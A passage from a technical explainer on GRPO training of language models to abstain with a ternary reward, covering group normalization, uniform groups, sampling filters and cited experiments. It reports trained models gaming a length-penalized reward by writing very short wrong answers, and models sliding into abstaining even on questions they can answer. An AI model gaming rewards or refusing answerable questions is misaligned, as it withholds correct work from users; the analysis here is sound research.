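| 0.9 | −0.051 | −0.003 |

The normalized push reaches zero at an answer rate of about 0.72, far above 1/8, so a model would settle there even though it should never answer this question. The push is very weak above that rate, so a model that started at 90% would come down slowly. As the group size G grows, the answer rate where the model settles for this question approaches 3.6/G, or about 1.4% for a group of 256.

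For some questions, training has no equilibrium short of always answering. For example, with G = 8, λ = 4 and q = 0.75, the normalized update favors answering at every answer rate.

With a penalty below 1, the balance point is unstable, so training moves the answer rate away from it. For G = 8, λ = 0.25 and q = 0.4, the push is zero at an answer rate of about 23%. Training pushes the model toward always answering, as intended, if the rate is above that point, and toward never answering if it is below. The outcome therefore depends on the starting answer rate and on how noise shifts it.

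An answer rate that levels off near 1/G does not by itself confirm the prediction. Some trainers discard uniform groups and sample again, and Che and colleagues show that a strong KL penalty can then stall the rate at about the same place. They suggest repeating the run with a different KL penalty, which would move a plateau caused by the penalty but not one caused by normalization.

### Questions of mixed difficulty

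So far each question has had its own answer rate. A real model uses the same parameters for all questions, so the push from one question also affects the others, and the average push over the training set matters. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) calculates such an average for a closely related reward.

Their main task asks whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. When it does not follow, the model can claim that it does, which always earns a reward of b, or attempt a refutation, which earns r if a checker accepts it and 0 otherwise. Attempting a refutation has the higher expected reward when qr/b > 1, where q is the probability that the checker accepts it. The ternary reward has the same form if we add λ to all three rewards, which gives λ for abstaining, 1 + λ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The condition then becomes q > t\*.

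To see what dividing by the standard deviation would do, Bottman and Oblomkov sampled 16 responses from a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model on each of 1,000 such problems. The checker accepted 77% of the attempted refutations. They computed the average push for groups of eight from the success rate on each problem. In theory, the mean-centred push changes sign at qr/b = 1.00 if every problem has the same attempt rate. At the model's actual rates, it changed sign at 0.97. The normalized push changed sign at 0.77, where r equals b.

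The reason is similar to that for the seven-correct group above. When r is only slightly larger than b and all the attempts in a group succeed, the rewards differ very little, but dividing by the group's standard deviation still gives the attempts a large advantage. On these problems, such groups outweighed the groups with failed attempts. Bottman and Oblomkov note that the result depends on how success rates vary across problems, so two training sets with the same average accuracy can have different thresholds.

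For the ternary reward, the ratio r/b becomes (1 + λ)/λ, which is above 1 for every finite penalty. On questions with the same spread of success rates, the normalized push would therefore favor answering no matter how large λ is. At λ = 9, the designer wants answers only above 90% accuracy, but training would still reinforce answering by a model that is right 77% of the time.

Bottman and Oblomkov did not train a model with the division, so their figure is a prediction. All of their runs used mean-centred advantages.

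### Tests of the predictions

Che and colleagues checked their formulas against data from a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, without retraining it. They collected and graded its answers to short factual questions from two public datasets, TriviaQA and PopQA. They then attached a small decision rule with four adjustable parameters. The rule took the model's relative preference for the "answer" and "abstain" symbols and returned the probability of answering.

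They shifted the rule to set the answer rate to values between 0.001% and 10%. At each answer rate, they measured the push for groups of 64 and 256 and for penalties of 1, 4 and 9. They compared the results with exact predictions based on how often the stored answers were correct.

| Quantity | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of normalized push above the knee | 0.5 | 0.507 |
| Slope of mean-centred push | 1 | 0.951 |
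| Factor by which the knee moves from G = 64 to G = 256 | about 4 | 3.79 |

The slopes are on logarithmic scales, so 0.5 means growth in proportion to √p and 1 means growth in proportion to p. As the group grows, the knee moves down to an answer rate roughly a quarter as high. Below the knee, the penalty did not change the push at any answer rate tested.

The agreement is close, though Che and colleagues had set generous margins for failure. For example, they would have accepted any shift of the knee between a factor of 2 and a factor of 8. The experiment mainly confirms the arithmetic of the advantages on realistic accuracies. It cannot show whether full training would settle at the predicted answer rates, because the language model's parameters never changed. Che and colleagues also planned to compare how quickly the mean reward changed under the two kinds of advantage, but could not because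 the runs had no suitable stretch of training in common.

Some evidence comes from full models. He et al. trained Qwen3-4B-Base to follow a confidence threshold stated in each prompt, using mean-centred advantages and penalties that varied with the threshold. The model learned to abstain more at higher thresholds. When they restored the division by the group's standard deviation, its abstention rates at thresholds of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 were nearly the same throughout training. This fits the claim that normalization erases much of the penalty, but it does not show which threshold the model followed instead.

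*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* tests a computed resting point directly, but for a reward that gives a bonus for diverse answers and has no abstentions. For groups of four, dividing by the standard deviation was predicted to move the resting point from 0.875 to 0.686, and a trained 9-billion-parameter model ended at 0.695. For groups of eight, the predicted move was from 0.792 to 0.713, and the model ended at 0.717. A large model can evidently settle near the point that this kind of calculation predicts.

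The corresponding experiment for abstention would be to train a full model with normalization and a penalty well above 1, then check whether it answers questions with q between 1/2 and t\*. In Che and colleagues' full-model runs, abstaining spread to questions the model could answer, but those runs do not test this because they used advantages without the division.

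## What happens when every answer in a group gets the same reward?

When every answer in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero, whether or not GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Eight wrong answers at λ = 9 earn a total of −72, but their advantages are zero, just as they would be for eight correct answers. Only the KL penalty, which is separate from the reward, can still change the model on such a question.

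A uniform group can be all correct, all wrong or all abstaining, and in each case every answer's advantage is zero. This does little harm when all the answers are correct, since the model already does what the designer wants. When all are wrong, the model should either find the answer or abstain, but the group doesn't push it toward either. When all abstain, that is the right choice only if the model's chance of being correct is below t\*, and the group contains no answers from which to estimate that chance. A developer can tell the groups apart by their mean reward, which is +1 if all are correct, −λ if all are wrong and 0 if all abstain.

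### How often groups are uniform

Let c, w and a be the probabilities that the model's response to a question is correct, wrong or an abstention. The model samples the G answers independently, so the chance of a uniform group is

c^G + w^G + a^G.

If a model answers a question wrong 95% of the time and abstains the other 5%, a group of eight answers will be either all wrong or all abstentions with probability 0.95⁸ + 0.05⁸, or about 66%. Practically all of these groups contain only wrong answers.

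Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the chance of mixed rewards in a group of G answers, each correct with probability c, as 1 − c^G − (1 − c)^G. The chance that every answer gets the same reward is therefore c^G + (1 − c)^G. In the example, c is zero, so every group is uniform under this reward. The ternary reward restores a signal to the 34% of groups that contain both wrong answers and abstentions.

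| Correct | Wrong | Abstaining | Uniform at G = 8, ternary reward | Uniform at G = 8, 1/0 reward | Uniform at G = 64, ternary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 5% | 66% | 100% | 4% |
| 9% | 81% | 10% | 19% | 47% | under 0.1% |
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 2% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 8% | 2% | 43% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 99% | 92% | 96% | 53% |

The ternary reward avoids identical rewards in only one extra case, when a group contains both wrong answers and abstentions but no correct answers. It therefore helps most on questions the model rarely gets right, but it helps little when abstentions are rare. A model that abstains once in a thousand attempts will produce an abstention in fewer than 1% of its groups of eight.

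Uniform groups are common. In *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained six models on mathematics with 1/0 rewards and found that 28% to 45% of groups were uniform. Across 245 training setups, a higher share of uniform groups in the first 100 steps was associated with lower final accuracy (a correlation of −0.785). The setups also differed in model size and question difficulty, which affect accuracy directly, so the correlation does not show how much the uniform groups themselves reduced accuracy.

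### Abstention that never comes back

GRPO can only reinforce answers that the model has sampled. If every answer in a group is wrong, the group contains no abstention to reinforce, however high the reward for abstaining.

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can persist even after the reward changes. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained in two stages on NaturalQuestions, a set of short factual questions. In one version, the first stage used only the 1/0 reward. The second stage then gave +1 for abstaining whenever a group held no correct answer, and −1 for a wrong answer. The final model got 55.5% of the test questions right and 44.5% wrong, and it never abstained on these or on three other datasets. Before this training, the model had abstained on 6% of NaturalQuestions.

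The model had many chances to abstain in the second stage. If that stage covered half of the 19,200 training questions, with eight samples each, the model wrote about 77,000 answers. A single abstention in a group with seven wrong answers would have received an advantage of +2.65. Gao and colleagues explain the result by saying that none of the sampled groups contained an abstention.

Rewarding abstention on only a quarter of the first-stage questions, with the 1/0 reward on the rest, was enough to keep the model abstaining. The final model abstained on 47% of the test questions, answered 39.3% correctly and answered 13.7% incorrectly.

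### Groups with nothing but abstentions

A model can also get stuck at the other extreme. In one of Gao and colleagues' runs, which used the ordinary ternary reward at λ = 1 and a batch size of 64, the model quickly began abstaining on every question. All the answers in each group then got the same reward, and learning stopped.

Learning slows well before that point. At an answer rate of 1%, about 8% of groups of eight contain an answer. At 0.1%, only 0.8% do, so a batch of 64 questions yields one informative group every two steps on average. Even that group contains just one answer to show whether answering earns more reward than abstaining.

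### Discarding uniform groups and sampling again

The best-known remedy is to replace groups whose rewards are all the same with groups whose rewards differ. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system, calls this dynamic sampling. The trainer samples more questions than it needs, discards those whose answers are all correct or all incorrect, and continues until the batch is full. As a model improves, more questions get only correct answers. Without the filter, each batch would then contain fewer useful questions and the updates would be noisier.

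Che and colleagues prove that discarding uniform groups does not change the reward's average contribution to the update per sampled answer. Let u be the probability that a group is not uniform, and let E be the average update from a non-uniform group.

1. Without the filter, uniform groups contribute zero, so the average update from a group is uE. The group uses G answers, which makes uE/G per answer.
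2. With the filter, the trainer has to sample 1/u groups on average to find one that it can keep. This takes G/u answers and gives an update of E.
3. Dividing E by G/u gives uE/G again.

At a group size of eight and an answer rate of 0.1%, the trainer samples about 125 groups, or 1,000 responses, for each group it keeps. The filtered run makes one large update where the unfiltered run would make 125 updates, nearly all of them zero, so the total update is the same on average.

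The KL penalty does not cancel in this way, because the trainer applies it once per update. Over those 1,000 answers, the unfiltered run applies it 125 times and the filtered run once. The filter therefore makes the KL penalty 125 times weaker relative to the reward, at a point when the model has moved far from its starting behavior.

Che and colleagues also calculate how strong the penalty must be to stop a model from sliding into abstention under the filter. For a model that starts out answering 88% of the time and gets 30% of its answers right, the coefficient must exceed about 0.26 for groups of eight and 0.52 for groups of 64. The answer rate then stalls near 1/G, where G is the group size. With a smaller coefficient, the answer rate keeps falling. Gao and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001, which is fairly ordinary.

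The proof concerns average updates with plain gradient steps. Clipping, or an optimizer such as Adam that rescales each update, can break the exact equality. The filter may also still reduce noise. Che and colleagues confirmed the result numerically to six significant figures. They also planned to test it on a language model's stored answers, but so few groups were informative that the filter used up its sampling budget at the first step.

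DAPO reports that training with the filter reaches the same performance faster. This is compatible with the proof, since each filtered step draws on more answers. The extra sampling can take a lot of compute. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), about a model for Chinese school mathematics, reports generating up to 3 to 9 times as many answers per batch. The time needed may increase by less, because a few very long answers often determine how long a batch takes.

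*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that the filter mostly discards very hard and very easy questions, so training concentrates on those in the middle. GRPO has much the same bias without the filter, since the discarded groups would have contributed nothing. The paper proposes sampling more answers to hard questions instead. For the model that abstains 5% of the time, going from eight answers to 64 would cut the chance of a uniform group from 66% to 4%. Extra samples would not help a model that never abstains.

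*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) raises a different objection, that on hard questions the filter amplifies the penalty on wrong answers far more than the reward for correct ones. But the filter changes only the average and leaves the advantages in the remaining groups as they were. With a 1% chance of success and groups of eight, the average advantage of a wrong answer becomes about 15 times as large because most wrong answers are in all-wrong groups, where their advantage is zero, and the filter removes those zeros from the average.

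### What the filter should measure

With 1/0 rewards, the answers in a group all get the same reward only when they are all correct or all incorrect. With ternary rewards, a group with no correct answers can still have different rewards if some answers are wrong and others abstain. DAPO's rule keeps a group only if some but not all of its answers are correct, so it also discards these mixed groups. Their advantages are nonzero, so Che and colleagues' proof does not cover the rule. If the model answers a question wrong 95% of the time and abstains 5% of the time, the rule discards every group for that question, and the model never learns to prefer abstaining on it.

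Filtering out groups whose rewards are all equal can fail badly if the reward includes anything besides the outcome. Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on school mathematics with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a length penalty of up to 0.3. Wrong answers of different lengths then get slightly different rewards, so an all-wrong group passes the filter. Normalization scales these small differences up to match those in other groups, and the model learns to write shorter wrong answers.

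Yu ran DAPO's trainer twice for 40 steps, changing only the quantity the filter checked. When it checked accuracy, the share of correct answers rose from 71% to 76%, and 29 of the 40 steps needed a second round of sampling. When it checked the reward, accuracy fell from 72% to 16% and the average answer shrank from 266 tokens to 14. No step in that run needed a second round, and the trainer gave no warning.

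In a separate set of experiments, four runs with the reward filter ended at an average accuracy of 4%, compared with 75% for four runs with the accuracy filter. Removing the division by the standard deviation also prevented the collapse. In an all-wrong group whose rewards range from −0.30 to −0.05, the advantages reach about ±1.4 with the division and ±0.12 without it. The risk of collapse depends on what the extra term encourages. Single runs of 40 steps that rewarded longer wrong answers, or wrong answers in the right format, did not collapse.

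Yu recommends filtering on the task outcome, separately from any such extra term. In abstention training, the outcome is correct, abstaining or wrong, and a filter can check whether all the answers in a group have the same outcome.

| Group | Filter on accuracy | Filter on the three outcomes | Filter on a reward with a length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct, all wrong or all abstaining | Discards | Discards | Keeps if lengths differ |
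| Wrong and abstaining | Discards | Keeps | Keeps |
| Correct and at least one other outcome | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |

Yu did not study abstention, but the same arithmetic applies to a group where every answer abstains. With a length penalty, the shortest refusal would get a large positive advantage, although it is no more correct than the others.

### Adding virtual rewards

He, Sun and colleagues built their method, AVSPO, for 1/0 rewards. It keeps groups in which every answer gets the same reward and creates a training signal for them.

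1. The trainer measures the share of uniform groups in the batch. If this exceeds a threshold, which starts at 0.5 and adapts during training, the trainer adds virtual rewards to each uniform group. It adds at least one and at most G, with more when uniform groups are more common.
2. In an all-correct group, the virtual rewards are evenly spaced between 0 and 1. In an all-wrong group, they are small positive numbers up to 0.1.
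3. The trainer recalculates the mean and standard deviation with the virtual rewards included, and uses them to compute the advantages of the real answers.

If 55% of groups are uniform, a group of eight gets six virtual rewards. Each real answer then has an advantage of +0.73 if the group is all correct and −0.73 if it is all wrong. The virtual rewards in the all-wrong group are small, but this doesn't affect the advantage because dividing by the standard deviation cancels their scale.

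AVSPO lowered the share of uniform groups from 28–45% to 11–18%. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks was about 4 to 6 percentage points higher than with GRPO. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 58.6% to 67.2%. Applying the method only to all-wrong groups gave 63.2%, and applying it only to all-correct groups gave 60.8%. On the 7-billion-parameter version, DAPO's filter reached 68.3% with 1.8 times the sampling, while AVSPO reached 74.1% with no extra sampling.

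Part of AVSPO's gain over GRPO is a smaller drop in accuracy from the untrained model. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 86.3% on GSM8K before training, 65.3% after GRPO and 69.7% after AVSPO. Five of the six models scored lower on GSM8K after AVSPO than before training.

He, Sun and colleagues prove that, in an all-wrong group, the added signal lowers the total probability of wrong answers on average. But if the model has no chance of producing anything except wrong answers, that total is already 1 and cannot fall. The updates then average out to zero, so the method can't restore abstention on a question where the model never samples it.

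In an all-abstaining group, every reward is 0, so the formula would treat the group as all wrong and give each abstention a negative advantage. This could counter abstention collapse, but it would push the model to answer just as strongly when it didn't know the answer as when it did. When nearly every group of eight is all abstaining, the advantage of each abstention is −0.81. A direct calculation that also includes the few groups containing one answer puts the threshold at about 0.35, whatever the penalty, compared with 0.5 without the virtual rewards.

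The direction of the push also depends on the arbitrary choice of whether to add λ to all three rewards, which changes nothing in ordinary GRPO. With this shift, an all-abstaining group would have positive rewards, so the formula would treat it as all correct and the virtual rewards would reinforce abstaining. The formula does not cover negative rewards, so it cannot handle all-wrong groups without the shift. A developer using virtual rewards with the ternary reward would have to decide separately how to treat an all-abstaining group, and the group provides no evidence for that decision.

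### Getting different answers into the group

Other methods change what the model samples. In *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4-Turbo write three rephrasings of each mathematics question and pooled the answers to all four versions into one group. The share of uniform groups fell by 18.6% for one untrained model and 13.8% for another. Some of that drop must come from having 32 answers in a group instead of eight.

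Xia and colleagues deal only with all-wrong groups. They train a second model to write a hint from a failed attempt and the reference solution, then sample new answers to the question with the hint attached. They favor hints that produce both right and wrong answers, and whose right answers would still be fairly likely without the hint. This can teach a model to solve more questions, but the new groups of right and wrong answers still contain no abstentions.

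The simplest way to get abstentions is to ask for them in the prompt. Gao and colleagues told the model in every prompt to reply "I don't know" if it was uncertain. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then abstained on 6% of NaturalQuestions, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 32.5%. If those rates were the same for every question, 39% of Llama's groups of eight answers and 96% of Qwen's would contain at least one abstention. The instruction alone doesn't prevent training from eliminating abstention, since it was also in the prompts of the run whose first stage did so.

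Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate written answers, can make it abstain much more often. For comparison, Gao and colleagues tested R-Tuning, an earlier method that replaces the answers to questions the model is unsure about with "I don't know" and fine-tunes the model on the result. R-Tuning raised Llama's abstention rate on NaturalQuestions from 6% to 56.8% but lowered its accuracy from 38.7% to 24.8%. Gao and colleagues did not follow it with reinforcement learning, so their results don't show whether fine-tuning this way first would help GRPO.

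A trainer could also add a prewritten "I don't know" to a group where every answer is wrong. Unlike a virtual reward, this answer has text that the update can make more likely. But the model did not write it, so the update would need to correct for how unlikely the model was to produce it.

The choice of training questions also matters. Gao and colleagues used their full two-stage method to train a model on questions it already got right about 90% of the time. Nearly every group then contained a correct answer, and in such groups an abstention counts as an error under their reward. The trained model abstained on 0.5% of the test questions and answered 51% of the test questions incorrectly.

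## What does the model learn on questions it always fails?

If a model has no chance of answering a question correctly (q = 0), it can only answer wrongly or abstain. As long as it gives only wrong answers, every response in a group gets the same reward, so the reward doesn't change the model. The model starts learning from the question when it first samples an "I don't know".

### From the first abstention to a uniform group

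The group then holds only two different rewards, so the advantages depend on the number of abstentions and not on the penalty λ. For a group of eight they are:

| Abstentions | Wrong answers | Advantage of each abstention | Advantage of each wrong answer | Total for the abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | none sampled | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +2.65 |
| 4 | 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +4.00 |
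| 7 | 1 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | none sampled | 0 |

The first abstention in a group gets a large positive advantage. When half the group abstains, each abstention gets less than half as much, and when seven abstain, each gets only +0.38, while the one remaining wrong answer gets a much larger negative advantage. Once all eight abstain, the rewards are all equal again and have no further effect.

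Each abstention counts for less as abstentions become common, but there are more of them. With k abstentions, their advantages add up to √(k(8 − k)), which is largest at k = 4. The abstention rate on the question therefore rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The next table gives the average push on the log-odds of abstaining, before multiplying by the learning rate. (The figures come from summing over all possible groups.)

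| Abstention rate | Share of uniform groups | Average push toward abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 0.03 |
| 5% | 66% | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.46 |
| 95% | 66% | 0.12 |
| 99% | 92% | 0.03 |

With plain gradient steps, going from 1% to 5% takes about one and a half times as long as going from 5% to 95%. Going from 95% to 99% takes as long as going from 1% to 5%.

A model is rarely trained on one question often enough to go through the whole sequence. Gao and colleagues trained for a single pass over their questions, and Pan and colleagues' 20 training steps amount to about two passes. The sequence instead happens across many similar questions, because an update on one question changes how the model responds to others. Che and colleagues found in their full-model runs that these others can include questions the model is able to answer.

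### Why a designer may want this

A question that the model always gets wrong is below every threshold, so a model that maximizes the ternary reward should abstain on it. This fits what Wei and colleagues observed in TruthRL, where abstentions became more common in groups without a correct answer and rarer in groups with one. The questions in each kind of group change from step to step, so the trends don't track a fixed set of questions, but both go in the direction the designer would want.

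Wei and colleagues tested Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and supplied up to 50 web pages with each question. On the questions that almost none of the methods they compared could answer, the model trained with the ternary reward abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong 15.5% of the time. The model trained with the binary reward and the one fine-tuned on the reference answers were both wrong on nearly all of these questions.

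Compared with the binary reward, the ternary reward roughly halved wrong answers on the full test set, from 39.5% to 19.4%, but also lowered correct answers from 60.3% to 56.6%.

The hard subset shows that the ternary-trained model recognizes many questions that models can't answer after training with either reward. But we can't tell from this subset whether the model gave up on questions it could have learned to answer. Almost every method failed on these questions, so the subset leaves out most of those that the binary-trained model answered correctly and the ternary-trained model did not.

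Pan and colleagues propose encouraging abstention even more in groups without a correct answer. Their modified abstention reward, based on the group's hit rate, equals +1 in such a group, the same as for a correct answer. Normalization cancels this increase in a group containing only wrong answers and abstentions, so a bonus affects that group only if it is added after normalization, as in their final method.

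### How common wrong-and-abstain groups are

Gao and colleagues argue the opposite, that these groups teach the model to abstain too much too early. They sampled eight responses per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA, and sorted the groups by the outcomes they contained. They left out uniform groups and groups with only correct and wrong answers, because neither directly changes how often the model abstains.

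Three kinds of group remained:

- wrong answers and abstentions,
- correct answers and abstentions,
- all three outcomes.

Groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions were the most common, and they constantly pushed the model toward abstaining. Gao and colleagues argue that this push drives the model into an "abstention trap" before it has explored which questions it can answer.

The count alone doesn't prove that this push is harmful. If a model abstained only on questions it could never answer, every group containing both answers and abstentions would be of this kind, with all its answers wrong. Whether the push is harmful depends on how many of these groups come from questions that the model could answer, now or after more training.

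### Hard questions that look impossible

A group may contain no correct answer even when the model can sometimes answer the question. If each response is correct with probability c, the chance that none of the G responses is correct is (1 − c)^G.

| Chance that a response is correct | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% | 81% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
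| 10% | 66% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 41% | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% |

Abstentions count as misses here, so c falls as the model abstains more, and the model has fewer correct answers to learn from. If a model gets a question right in 10% of its answers and always answers, 57% of its groups of eight contain a correct answer. If it answers half the time, 34% do, and if it answers one time in ten, 8% do.

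The penalty determines whether pushing the model to abstain on such a question is a mistake. At λ = 1 the threshold is 0.5, so a model with a 10% chance of being correct should abstain, and training with the exact value of q would push it the same way. When q is above the threshold, the sampled answers are rarely all wrong while the model is still answering the question. At q = 0.6, eight answers are all wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

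When the penalty is small, group normalization can push the model to abstain on a question it should answer. If λ is 1/19, or about 0.053, then t\* is 0.05, and the designer wants the model to answer a question it has a 10% chance of getting right. In a group with one abstention and seven answers to such a question, all seven answers are wrong 48% of the time, and the abstention then gets the full advantage of +2.65. In other cases the abstention gets a negative advantage, but usually a small one of −0.25 or −0.48. Its average advantage is about +1.1, which strongly favours abstaining. With mean-centred advantages, the average would be −0.05.

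This λ is equivalent to an abstention reward of −0.9, the value at which the answer rate dropped abruptly in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*. Much of that drop could come from hard questions whose groups happen to contain no correct answer.

Gao and colleagues tested the effect of group size, but with their own reward, under which a missed success changes the reward for abstaining from −1 to +1. With groups of four, the trained Llama model answered 32.2% of NaturalQuestions correctly and abstained on 56.8%. With groups of eight, it answered 42.7% correctly and abstained on 40.6%. They attribute the difference to solvable questions being wrongly marked as unsolvable when groups are small. Groups of 16 gave almost the same result as groups of eight, so the misses that remain with groups of eight apparently did little harm in this setup.

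Small groups also give biased estimates on hard questions when they do contain a correct answer. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes rewards of 1 and 0. Suppose the true success rate is 5%. The measured rate in a group of eight can be 0 or 12.5%, but nothing in between. A group produces an update only if it contains a correct answer, so its measured rate is too high, and the calculated advantage understates how much better than usual that answer was. This is true of every group that produces an update when the true success rate is below 1/G.

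Dividing by the standard deviation does not fix the error. At a 5% success rate, a correct answer would have an advantage of 4.36 if GRPO used the true mean and standard deviation, but in a group of eight its advantage is at most 2.65.

Yang, Chen and colleagues note that the group mean is unbiased over all groups, including the uniform ones. It is biased only when the uniform groups are excluded, so this bias does not by itself move the threshold for mean-centred advantages. The bias does mean that a rare success on a hard question gets less reinforcement than its rarity would justify.

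### Which of these questions can the model still learn?

Whether the ternary reward favors abstaining on a question depends on the model's current accuracy. At λ = 1, it favors abstaining on a question the model answers correctly 10% of the time, but training can raise that accuracy, so abstaining may be the wrong choice by the end of training.

The best evidence on factual questions comes from Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Reasoning*. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers, and did not let the models reason before answering. They removed every test question that asked for a fact in the training set, so the models could not have learned the test answers during this training.

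Before training, they drew 128 answers to each test question. They then looked at the questions where the model's single most likely answer was wrong.

- Where 9 to 16 of the 128 samples were correct, a success rate of roughly 7% to 13%, the trained model answered about 52% of the questions correctly.
- Where none of the 128 was correct, it answered between 6% and 13% correctly, depending on the model and dataset.

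For questions with 9 to 16 correct samples, a group of eight would contain no correct answer between 34% and 56% of the time, yet training fixed about half of these questions. Abstention training could easily have taught the model to abstain on them before it learned to answer them. Training fixed only about one in ten of the questions with no correct sample, so a model would usually be right to abstain on those.

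But those questions were unusually useful for training. Yang, Zang and colleagues trained separate models on questions grouped by how often the original model had answered them correctly. The questions with no correct answer in 128 samples made up only about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone gave about 83% of the improvement from training on the full set. The model has a small chance of answering some of these questions correctly. A question with a 1% success rate, for example, has a 28% chance of getting no correct answer in 128 samples. During training, the model occasionally answered one of these questions correctly, and GRPO then made that answer more likely.

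Practising on a question can therefore help the model even when it would do better to abstain. The ternary reward uses the same responses to teach the model how to answer and whether to answer, so the model learns to abstain before it has had much chance to find a rare correct answer. Yang, Zang and colleagues did not include a separate reward for abstaining, so they did not test how much of the improvement would remain with one.

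SimpleQA is an exception. The three models answered between 3.6% and 5.4% of its questions correctly before training and between 3.9% and 4.7% after it. They kept answering these hard questions but learned almost nothing and still got more than 95% wrong after training, so abstaining would have been much better.

In mathematics, a model can also find a correct answer without learning from it. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) followed problems that a model initially solved less than 10% of the time. The researchers trained each model three times, rewarding only correct answers. They called a problem unlearnable if the model had found correct answers to it during training but still solved it less than 10% of the time at the end.

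| Model | Learned | Not learned despite correct answers | No correct answer during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.6% | 30.2% | 23.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 31.6% | 21.9% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.2% | 16.7% | 47.2% |

The rows do not add up to 100% because some problems fell into different classes in different runs. Between a seventh and a third of the hard problems were learned in all three runs. At λ = 1, a ternary reward would have favored abstaining on all of them at the start.

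Chen and colleagues tried giving the model more correct answers to learn from on the unlearnable problems. In one experiment, they made sure that each group of eight contained one correct answer, reusing earlier ones where necessary. In another, they raised the group size to 64. Neither change closed the gap with the learnable problems. The correct answers often came with incoherent or mistaken reasoning, which may explain why reinforcing them helped so little. If so, larger groups alone would not make such problems learnable, and the model gives up little by abstaining on them.

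A re-analysis by Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, suggests that the division between learnable and unlearnable problems is less sharp than it seemed. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B five times on 1,023 competition problems. The model improved on the supposedly unlearnable problems at about a third of the rate it did on the learnable ones. When they later sampled 128 answers to each of 218 problems that had earned no reward in training, the model solved 116 of them at least once.

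Chakma and colleagues also measured how reliably a few answers per problem identify the hard problems. They compared two lists of problems with an estimated success rate of at most 10%, each based on a fresh set of answers from the same model. With eight answers per problem, they calculated that about 63% of the problems on either list would be on both. With 16 answers the overlap was 73%, and they projected that reaching 90% would take 242 answers per problem. Chance therefore partly determines which problems look hopeless in a group of eight.

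Sampling far more answers in advance doesn't solve the problem either. Wei and colleagues marked a question as beyond the model's knowledge if all 256 sampled answers were wrong. In one version of TruthRL, they gave +1 for abstaining on these questions and kept the ternary reward for the rest. On CRAG, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones was 32.7 points, compared with 37.2 for the plain ternary reward. They suggest that the labels went out of date as the model learned.

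### What happens when these groups give no signal

Under the binary reward, groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions have no effect, so the model keeps attempting questions it always fails, and any correct answer that turns up gets a large positive advantage. Abstention still declines on these questions, because training on groups with correct answers makes abstention less likely in general.

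Gao and colleagues compared the two rewards on NaturalQuestions. The last column adds the average score at λ = 1.

| Model and training | Correct | Abstaining | Wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, binary | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% | +0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ternary | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | +0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% | −0.22 |
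| Qwen2.5-7B, binary | 37.0% | 0% | 63.0% | −0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ternary | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% | +0.07 |

Llama answered 21 percentage points more of the questions correctly with the binary reward than with the ternary reward. Part of that gap is intended. For example, if the model has a 40% chance of answering each of ten questions correctly, the rule at λ = 1 is to abstain, which on average gives up four correct answers to avoid six wrong ones. But both ternary-trained models also answered fewer questions correctly than before training, although binary training showed that they could have learned to answer many more.

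The ternary-trained models still have the higher average score at λ = 1. If the designer minds errors less, the binary-trained models score higher, Llama when λ is below about 0.66 and Qwen when it is below about 0.43. Retraining with a smaller λ might not recover the lost answers, because groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions produce the same advantages at every penalty above zero.

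## How can abstaining spread to questions the model can answer?

A language model uses the same parameters for every question, so an update that makes it abstain on a question it always fails can also make it abstain on others. If hard questions dominate training, the model can stop answering the easy ones too.

### How one question moves another

Bottman and Oblomkov work out the effect of a small training step. Let x_i be the log-odds of answering question i, and let P_i be the push that its group of samples gives to x_i. To a first approximation, the step changes the log-odds on any other question j by

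η × Σ_i P_i ⟨∇x_i, ∇x_j⟩,

where η is the learning rate. The gradient ∇x_i is the direction in which to move the parameters to raise x_i fastest, and the angle brackets are an inner product, which is large when two gradients point the same way. If the gradients of two questions were perpendicular, training on one would not affect the other.

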